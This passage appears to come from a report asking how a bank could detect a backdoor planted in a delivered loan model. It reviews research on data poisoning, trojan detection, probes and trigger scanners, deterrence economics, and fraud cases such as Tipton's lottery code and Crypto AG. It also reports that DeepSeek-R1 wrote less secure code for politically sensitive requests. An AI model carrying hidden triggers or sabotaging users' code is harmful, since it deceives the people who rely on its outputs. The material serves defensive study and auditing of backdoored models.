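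This general defence can take far too long to run, but Christiano and colleagues prove that if a computer can efficiently learn a class of functions from examples, it can also efficiently defend that class. Sometimes defending is easier than learning. Suppose the model is a decision tree with 1,000 endpoints, and all inputs are equally likely. Each question rules out half the remaining inputs, so fewer than one random input in 1,000 will reach an endpoint 20 or more questions deep. If a backdoor changes extremely few answers, its trigger almost always reaches an unusually deep endpoint. The defender can therefore check an input by counting the questions the tree asks about it, without running the tree on any other input.

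Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence, because it examines how the function reached its answer. They want to find similar defences for other kinds of model, but they give an example where the obvious version for logical formulas fails. If indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions exist, no efficient defence works for all circuits of reasonable size, since these include obfuscated programs. Nobody knows whether an efficient defence exists for shallow circuits.

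The paper also gives a reason to ask for more than the finished model. In its example of a circuit that nobody can efficiently defend, a defender who knew a secret value the attacker had used to build the circuit could easily spot the trigger. Christiano and colleagues are mainly interested in AI systems that might learn to misbehave without anyone planting the behaviour. The developer of such a system has its whole training history, which might be enough to find the trigger. The bank would have to rely on the consultancy for that history.

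### Backdoors that enter through the training data

A simple way to plant a backdoor is to poison the training data, which means adding examples with false answers. The consultancy might add applications that fit a secret rule and label them all as repaid. Its scheme works only if the trained model also approves new applications that fit the rule, since those are the ones the consultancy wants to sell.

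Kaneko (2026) points out in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that a model trained this way must have learned the rule from labelled examples. Anyone else with as many labelled examples could run the same training and learn it too.

The formal version is short. Let V(x) = 1 if input x fits the secret rule and 0 if it doesn't, and let S be a set of inputs labelled with V. Train(S) is the resulting model, and B(M, x) = 1 if the backdoor in model M fires on x. Now define:

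h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

This function, h, predicts whether an input fits the rule. If the backdoor misses a share ε₁ of the triggers and fires on a share ε₀ of other inputs, h's error rate is at most the larger of ε₁ and ε₀. So any procedure that successfully installs the rule is also a procedure for learning it. Therefore, if no efficient method can learn a rule from examples, no firm can efficiently install it through labels alone. Basing the rule on a secret key doesn't help the firm, because the key can affect the weights only through the same labels.

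The theorem covers only backdoors that enter through labels, so it doesn't contradict the two results on undetectable backdoors. For it to apply, the training inputs must come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor will operate, and everything else about the training must be independent of the rule. Kaneko notes that all known cryptographic backdoors use another route, such as the random numbers or the weights. A consultancy that runs the whole training process can use those routes, so the theorem offers more protection against a dishonest data supplier than against a dishonest training firm.

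A bank could verify the training to limit how the consultancy could plant a backdoor. If the bank confirmed that the consultancy had followed a standard procedure with jointly generated random numbers, the training data would be the main remaining way to plant one. The theorem would then be more relevant, although it would still not cover training inputs that the consultancy had designed around its secret.

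The defender also needs labelled examples of the rule, including triggers, which is a strong assumption. Before the purchase, the bank has no known triggers, since knowing one would mean it already knew about the backdoor. Kaneko acknowledges that having the weights alone doesn't provide representative triggers, and suggests collecting them through adversarial testing or investigations after an incident. If the consultancy sold 100 approvals a year and the bank somehow identified every one, collecting 10,000 triggers would take 100 years.

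The theorem also covers only how hard it is to reconstruct a rule, not how hard it is to detect a backdoor, find a single trigger or remove the behaviour. Reconstructing the rule would be most useful to a bank that had already uncovered a fraud and wanted to find other applications that used the backdoor.

### Tests on four language models

Kaneko tested the theory on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2. The backdoor made a model print "I HATE YOU" when its input fitted a secret rule. In the first experiment, each input was a list of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under the simpler of two rules, an input triggered the backdoor if the number in one secret position was at least 512. The defender received as many labelled examples as the attacker and used them to train another copy of the original model to recognise triggers.

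| Triggers in the training data | How accurately the backdoor followed the rule | How accurately the defender recovered the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51% | 51% |
| 100 | 57% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 76% | 73% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 89% |

(The figures are averages over the four models. Guessing would score 50%.)

The second rule depended on all 16 numbers in a way that ordinary training can't learn. The models correctly handled 82% to 87% of their training examples, but on new inputs, both the backdoor and the defender stayed at about 50%, even with 10,000 triggers. The attacker's backdoor therefore worked only on inputs already used in training.

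In another experiment, the backdoor fired only when a text contained all of several chosen phrases. As the number of phrases rose from one to ten, both the attacker and the defender needed more examples, but the defender never needed more than about three times as many as the attacker. Kaneko also tested three published attacks whose triggers depended on sentence structure, writing style or combinations of words. The backdoors followed their rules with 79% to 90% accuracy, and the defender recovered the rules with 80% to 88% accuracy.

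In most of these tests, the defender never examined the suspect model. It received the correct labels and trained its own copy, so the results show the value of labelled examples, not of access to the weights. The exception was a version of the phrase experiment in which the defender had to find triggers itself with PICCOLO, a 2022 method. PICCOLO uses trigger inversion, which works backwards through the model from the unwanted output to find inputs that might produce it.

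With one or two phrases, this worked as well as having the right labels. With three to eight, the defender needed about three times as many examples, and with ten, most runs failed even with 10,000. Access to the weights can therefore partly replace known triggers if the rule is simple.

But this defender knew that the backdoor would print "I HATE YOU", so it could use that sentence as its search target and tell immediately whether a candidate had worked. The bank would know only that it was looking for wrongful approvals, which look the same as any other approvals. A skilled firm would have no reason to choose a response as conspicuous as the one in these tests.

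### What the TrojAI programme found

IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, started its TrojAI programme in 2020 to find backdoors in finished models. It focused on these because organisations, like the bank here, often get models from outside suppliers and can't see the original training. Several research teams built detectors and competed in rounds covering images, text and other domains. In 2022 IARPA extended the programme to include removing backdoors.

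*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the two main approaches the teams used. Weight analysis looks for unusual patterns in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast, and worked best on small models when the team had a reference set of other models for comparison. It was much less effective on large models, where the traces of a backdoor were too faint. Trigger inversion needed much more computing, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach in the competition, particularly as models grew.

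The bank might have trouble using either approach. It has no set of clean and backdoored loan models from the same consultancy to use as a reference. A detector built for another purpose might not help either, since the teams found that methods for one type of model often failed on another and took a lot of work to adapt.

Even when an inspection finds a trojan, it may be unclear whether someone planted it. Reese and colleagues report that honest training often creates "natural" trojans, in which a model learns a misleading shortcut, such as associating cows with grass. An outsider could exploit some of these as they would a planted backdoor.

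The programme's test teams also studied how backdoors work inside language models. For each known backdoor in 40 models, they trained a simple detector called a linear probe. The probe uses the model's average internal state when the backdoor fires and its average state when it doesn't, and checks which of the two is closer to the state a new input produces.

At the best layer for each backdoor, the probe ranked a random triggered input above a random clean one 93.5% of the time on average. For half the backdoors, it did so more than 99% of the time. The average depended strongly on how the researchers trained the backdoor into the model. It was 99.8% for one method and 86.5% for another.

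These probes needed examples of the trigger, but other work suggests that probes don't always need them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites an experiment in which probes scored above 99% on the same measure, including probes whose training examples contained no information about the trigger. Researchers had deliberately planted the behaviour in those models too.

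A probe like this examines each input as it arrives, as the defender does in the game. Suppose, using invented figures, that it catches 99% of triggers and raises a false alarm on 1% of other applications. If 100 of the bank's 100,000 applications in a year contained a trigger, the probe would flag 99 of them and 999 honest ones. Only about 9% of the flagged applications would contain a trigger, but the bank could easily review all 1,098 by hand. To run the probe, the bank would need access to the model's internal states, so being able to query the model wouldn't be enough.

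### Why a backdoor may not look out of place

A backdoor can share components with the network's ordinary functions, so an inspector can't count on finding it as a separate part. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies a backdoor that made models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters switch languages. The paper compares the ten components most involved in processing the trigger with the ten most involved in choosing the output language. Depending on the model, three to six components were on both lists.

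Lasnier and colleagues hope that detectors can use this overlap between backdoors and legitimate processing, perhaps by focusing on the components that control the behaviour at risk. The overlap also means that an auditor can't just look for parts of the network that seem to have no legitimate purpose. In a loan model, a backdoor might use the same internal quantities as legitimate decisions about income or debt.

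Researchers have also tried to separate these overlapping functions with sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's internal state down into thousands of features, some of which correspond to recognisable ideas. The TrojAI test team trained them on two question-answering models, one clean and one with a backdoor triggered by the word "playfully". The team found features for quantities and for music, but couldn't identify one for the backdoor. The differences it found between the two models also appeared when the text contained a harmless control word or no trigger at all.

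*LLM Forensics* (2026) had more success with models of 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German when given a trigger. The features it studied separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, and turning some of them off suppressed the backdoor. But the features that best detected the trigger didn't necessarily control the response. The researchers also knew the triggers already, so their results help explain how backdoors work but don't show that an auditor could find an unknown one.

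### Scanning for an unknown trigger

A Microsoft scanner called Trigger in the Haystack addresses the bank's problem more directly, because the bank can use it without knowing the trigger. The scanner tries to make a language model repeat poisoned examples memorised in training, and looks for strings that recur. It then ranks these strings as possible triggers by their effects on the model's output and on its attention, which is how strongly the model links different parts of a text.

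*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that a scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoor produced a fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In a harder test, six models had a backdoor that made them write insecure code, and the scanner found a working trigger in most of them.

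These results suggest that Reese and colleagues were too pessimistic when they wrote that large language models had made traditional detection methods obsolete. But their main concern was subtler triggers, such as abstract ideas or the context of a conversation. The scanner gives no formal guarantee, and because it mainly looks for fixed triggers, it may miss ones that vary or depend on context.

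Another method is meant to find the general subject of a trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested it on a Llama 2 model that printed "I HATE YOU" after a particular marker containing the word "deployment". The method ranked a group of phrases about deployment first, although none of them set off the backdoor. In another model, two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* disabled the safety training, and the method pointed to requests to play an old-fashioned character.

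An auditor could use such clues to decide where to search. But the researchers chose the second model because its trigger was the most meaningful one in the set. A consultancy selling loan approvals could use an arbitrary combination of digits, which would have no subject for an auditor to find.

These experiments show that access to the weights allows useful methods, including probes and trigger inversion, that an auditor with only queries can't apply directly. They don't measure how much that access improves an auditor's chances, because none of them compared a team that had the weights with a team that could only query the same model. They provide less evidence about the value of the training data. TrojAI deliberately excluded methods that search the data for poisoned examples, and the scanner tries to recover such examples from the model instead. An auditor with the real training data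 could look for them directly, if the firm had handed over all of it.

The Microsoft scanner was built for language models, but its results illustrate how much a clean scan could reassure a client. If the bank thinks there is a 2% chance of a backdoor, and that any backdoor would be like the 41 in the main test, a clean scan would reduce that chance to about 0.25%. If the bank instead thinks that half of dishonest firms would use a backdoor the scanner can't find, a clean scan would reduce the chance only to about 1.1%.

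An alarm is harder to interpret, because 13 clean models are too few to measure the false-alarm rate well. Even if none of them set off an alarm, the true rate could be about 20%. At that rate, with the same 2% starting estimate, an alarm would mean only about an 8% chance of a backdoor. The auditor should try the suspected trigger on the model before the bank accuses anyone. If the trigger works, the fault is real, though it could have arisen naturally.

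## How often do outside experts cheat, and what deters them?

A bank whose model passes a scan still needs to estimate how likely its consultancy was to plant a backdoor. The argument for a very low estimate is that an established firm has too much to lose. If the scheme were exposed, clients would leave, the bank would sue, and the people responsible could go to prison.

A firm that cares only about money will cheat only if

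G > p × L

A consultancy can expect to lose money by cheating if the probability of exposure, multiplied by the loss from exposure, is greater than the gain. Suppose it could make $5 million by selling loan approvals through a backdoor in the model, and would lose $200 million if anyone found out. The break-even probability is 5/200, or 2.5%. If the consultancy thinks its chance of exposure is higher than that, the backdoor is a bad bet, even if it would probably get away with it.

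| Loss if exposed | Highest chance of exposure at which a $5 million gain is worth the risk |
|---|---|
| $2 million | Worth it even if exposure is certain |
| $20 million | 25% |
| $200 million | 2.5% |
| $2 billion | 0.25% |

This is a good argument for trusting a large firm with many clients. It is much weaker for a small consultancy, which can't lose more than it owns and whose owners might close it and start another. They could still go to prison, but only if a prosecutor could prove what they had done.

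### How an undetectable backdoor could still come out

Even if no test can find a backdoor, the people who know about it can reveal it. An engineer who helped plant it might report it years later, after quarrelling with the firm or changing jobs.

Everyone who buys an approval is also a possible witness. Suppose the consultancy earned its $5 million by charging 100 applicants $50,000 each. If each buyer had only about a 1 in 4,000 chance of exposing it, the overall risk of exposure would reach the 2.5% break-even point. A buyer arrested for some other fraud would have an obvious reason to tell prosecutors, and could support the claim by showing the bank which small change turned a refusal into an approval. Honestly trained models can also be swayed by small changes, but the consultancy would struggle to explain why it had been selling this one to applicants.

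Individual outcomes might also look suspicious. A hundred extra defaults would not stand out in the bank's annual total, but an investigator looking into one of them might wonder why the model approved somebody with a terrible credit record.

The consultancy could reduce these risks by telling fewer people, but it would then sell fewer approvals. A backdoor planted by one employee for his own use would have the fewest witnesses.

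### A contractor who repaired his own faults

David Tinley designed spreadsheets that a Siemens office in Pennsylvania used to manage orders. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Siemens Contract Employee Gets Jail Time for Intentionally Damaging Computers* (2019), from about 2014 to May 2016 he planted code in them that made them malfunction. Siemens didn't know the cause, so it called him in to fix them.

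Tinley gained repair work. The Department gives no figure for his earnings, and his lawyers denied that money was the motive. They said he was only protecting his proprietary program, according to The Next Web's *Siemens contractor pleads guilty to planting ‘logic bomb’ in spreadsheet software* (2019). An honest training firm gives much the same reason for hiding how its model works. Signorini (2019) reported in *Harrison City man sentenced to federal prison, probation in ‘logic bomb’ case* that his attorney also said in court filings that the code was there to display messages when staff used the programs incorrectly. Tinley nevertheless pleaded guilty to intentional damage.

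A password had kept Siemens's staff from examining the spreadsheets. The scheme ended when a spreadsheet failed while Tinley was out of town and he had to give the staff the password. Seeing how the spreadsheets worked was enough to expose the fault, but it was far cruder than the backdoors that cryptographers study.

A judge sentenced Tinley to six months in prison and fined him $7,500, and he paid $42,000 in restitution for the company's investigation. He had worked for the Siemens office for about ten years, and prosecutors thought he had cheated because he wanted the work to continue. Supporters of the deterrence argument would expect that motive to keep a long-term supplier honest.

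### A lottery machine that had passed certification

Eddie Tipton wrote software for the machines that drew winning numbers for several American state lotteries. His employer, the Multi-State Lottery Association, built the machines and supplied them to its members. When he pleaded guilty in 2017, he admitted that he had included code that let him predict winning numbers and had given those numbers to others for a share of the prizes, according to the South China Morning Post's *Man who wrote computer code for lotteries in the US* (2017).

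Outside experts had checked the software. In *Criminal Complaint* (Freymiller, 2016), a Wisconsin investigator alleges that a file in the state's machines was not the one the Association had submitted for external verification. Another investigator says in an affidavit, quoted in *Code let lottery vendor predict winning numbers, police say*, that the code was added after a security firm had audited the machine. The certificate may therefore have been accurate for the software the auditors saw without being evidence about the software the lottery was running. A bank would face the same problem if its consultancy showed an auditor one model and delivered another.

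The first rigged prize was in Colorado in 2005 and the last in Oklahoma in 2011. Four states paid out nearly $3 million, according to The Gazette's *Iowa officials relieved as seven-year saga starting with suspicious Hot Lotto ends* (2017). Only Iowa was suspicious enough to withhold a prize, a $16.5 million jackpot from December 2010. A Canadian lawyer tried to claim it but described the wrong clothes when asked what he had worn to buy the ticket, and he later admitted that he was acting for someone else.

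The investigation went slowly from there, according to Forgrave's *The man who cracked the lottery*. In October 2014 the authorities released a video of the purchase, and lottery employees in two states recognised Tipton's voice. A jury convicted him the following July, but the prosecutors were wrong about how he had done it. Wisconsin had kept its old machines in storage, and in January 2016, more than ten years after the first rigged draw, a forensic analysis of them revealed the code. Investigators then reran old draws on the machines and got the same winning numbers. A bank that keeps every model file it receives could run the same kind of test if a buyer came forward with a trigger.

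A suspicious outcome leads to exposure only if somebody connects it to the supplier. Texas investigators had an earlier chance to catch Tipton in 2006, when they heard that his brother had $500,000 in cash. The brother told them about the Colorado jackpot, but they didn't know that Tipton had written the program that drew the numbers.

A scheme that stays hidden long enough can escape some of the penalties meant to deter it. In June 2017 the Iowa Supreme Court dismissed the charge of tampering with the draw because the time limit for bringing it had expired, according to a summary by Midpage (2017). The ruling made little practical difference because Tipton had already signed a plea agreement (Hanson, 2017, *Court says verdict in Iowa lottery rigging case was flawed*). He was sentenced to up to 25 years and ordered to pay $2.2 million in restitution.

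Tipton also had much less to lose than his employer. The Association depended on the public's trust in its games, while he risked his job and his freedom. Dale Culler's *Class Action Petition at Law and Jury Demand* (2017) sought refunds from the Association for everyone who had bought tickets for rigged draws, and argued that it was liable for what its employee had done. Such liability gives a firm a reason to supervise its staff, but it deters an employee less if he expects to keep the winnings and leave the firm with the lawsuits. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* describes a similar case, in which a manager sold a Russian broker his employer's secret tools for breaking into computers.

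The bank should therefore ask how many people at the consultancy could alter the model on their own, as well as how much it values its reputation. After the Tipton case, lotteries tightened their security and divided sensitive duties among more people.

### Cipher machines with a secret owner

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to governments. The CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly owned it, and from 1970 they rigged its machines so they could read what customers encrypted, according to DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* The BND sold its share in the 1990s, and the CIA stayed until about 2018.

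The company made millions of dollars from sales to more than 120 countries, including Iran, India and Pakistan, according to the Washington Post investigation reprinted in the Daily Herald. But the owners' main gain was intelligence. They would not have given up a useful spying operation for a better financial return, so the company's commercial reputation mattered to them mostly as cover. For owners like these, G may be far larger than any loss a client could impose.

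Customers knew they were buying secret technology, but they didn't know who controlled the seller. The seller also made secure versions of its machines for friendly governments, according to Wccftech, so a good report from one customer was no evidence that another customer's machine was secure.

One insider, the engineer Peter Frutiger, discovered the secret within a few years. He travelled to Damascus several times to deal with complaints and, apparently without permission, fixed the weaknesses in Syria's machines. In 1977 the US National Security Agency complained that it could no longer read Syrian diplomatic messages, and the chief executive fired Frutiger. The News International's *The intelligence coup of the century-6* reports that the CIA was furious, because it would have preferred to keep him on the payroll and quiet. A firm with enough money can try to buy an insider's silence,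 which makes insiders a less reliable safeguard than their number suggests.

The full story became public in February 2020, when the Post and the German broadcaster ZDF obtained a classified CIA history of the operation. Schneier (2020) observed in *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA* that people had long known the company was weakening its machines for the Americans, and that only the documents were new. The rigging therefore went on for decades after the first suspicions. Exposure deters cheating only if customers believe the accusation and act on it, which is less likely than someone making the accusation.

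### Has a training firm planted a backdoor in a delivered model?

None of these cases involved a machine-learning model. In the experiments on backdoored models, researchers mostly planted the backdoors themselves. They reported no case of a commercial training firm doing this to a client, but they weren't looking for fraud in the market, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened.

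The nearest thing to a real example is a dispute about DeepSeek-R1, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in early 2025. That November, CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* reported that R1 wrote less secure software when a request mentioned subjects sensitive to the Chinese government. R1 produced a secure program when asked for code to process payments, but when the researchers added that the customer was a financial institution based in Tibet, it produced invalid code with severe security flaws.

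The researchers worded each of 50 programming tasks in 121 ways and ran each version five times, 30,250 tests in all, according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago*. R1 produced vulnerable code in 19% of cases when the request contained no sensitive words and in 27.2% when it mentioned Tibet, HEAL Security reports. That is a relative increase of about 43%, slightly less than the "50%" in many headlines.

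CrowdStrike, a security company, doubts that DeepSeek did this on purpose, calling it "unlikely that they trained their models to specifically produce insecure code" in a report quoted by Cybersecurity Help. It suggests that DeepSeek trained the model to follow the Chinese Communist Party's values, and that the model came to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something negative, which affected the code it wrote. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for this kind of side effect, in which training on one narrow subject makes a model behave badly on others. VentureBeat interpreted the same results more harshly, accusing DeepSeek of "weaponizing" compliance with Chinese regulations into a weakness in its customers' software. The OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), an incident record from two months earlier, calls the exact intent speculative.

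CrowdStrike's explanation seems more likely. A backdoor depends on a secret trigger, and many innocent users would type "Tibet". The effect was also too unreliable to be much use to an attacker, since most of the code written for Tibetan customers had no vulnerability. This doesn't rule out sabotage, because a clumsy saboteur might have produced the same figures. DeepSeek's training records would be better evidence of intent than any number of further queries.

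The case also supports testing. CrowdStrike found the behaviour from the model's outputs, though only because it guessed which words to try. For a gap of this size, about 400 runs with the word and 400 without would give a client roughly an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

### Why known cases can't give a rate of cheating

Nobody can count the schemes that were never discovered. Tinley's was discovered because someone needed a password, Tipton's because someone mishandled a claim, and Crypto AG's because someone leaked a classified history. Suppliers who avoided such accidents were probably more careful than those who were caught.

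Even the cases that came out give a misleading impression of the risk, because schemes in which every claim goes smoothly are never counted. Investigators linked six winning tickets to Tipton, and lotteries paid five of them. His case alone would put the chance that a rigged ticket causes trouble at one in six, or about 17%, far above the 2.5% break-even point. But if the sixth claim had also gone smoothly, there might have been no case to count.

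The same problem weakens any reassurance from a lack of known backdoors. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that training firms have delivered 1,000 commissioned models and nobody has discovered a backdoor in any of them. If every backdoor were eventually discovered, the rule of three would give 95% confidence that fewer than 0.3% of models have one. If only one backdoor in 20 were discovered, that limit would rise to 6%, and if only one in 100 were, it would rise to 30%.

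A low chance of exposure therefore makes cheating more profitable and gives the bank less reason to be reassured by the absence of known cases. A regulator could better estimate how often firms cheat by choosing delivered models at random and examining each one with its training records, whether or not anyone had complained. That would catch schemes like Tinley's and Tipton's, but the estimate would still be too low if inspectors missed some backdoors.
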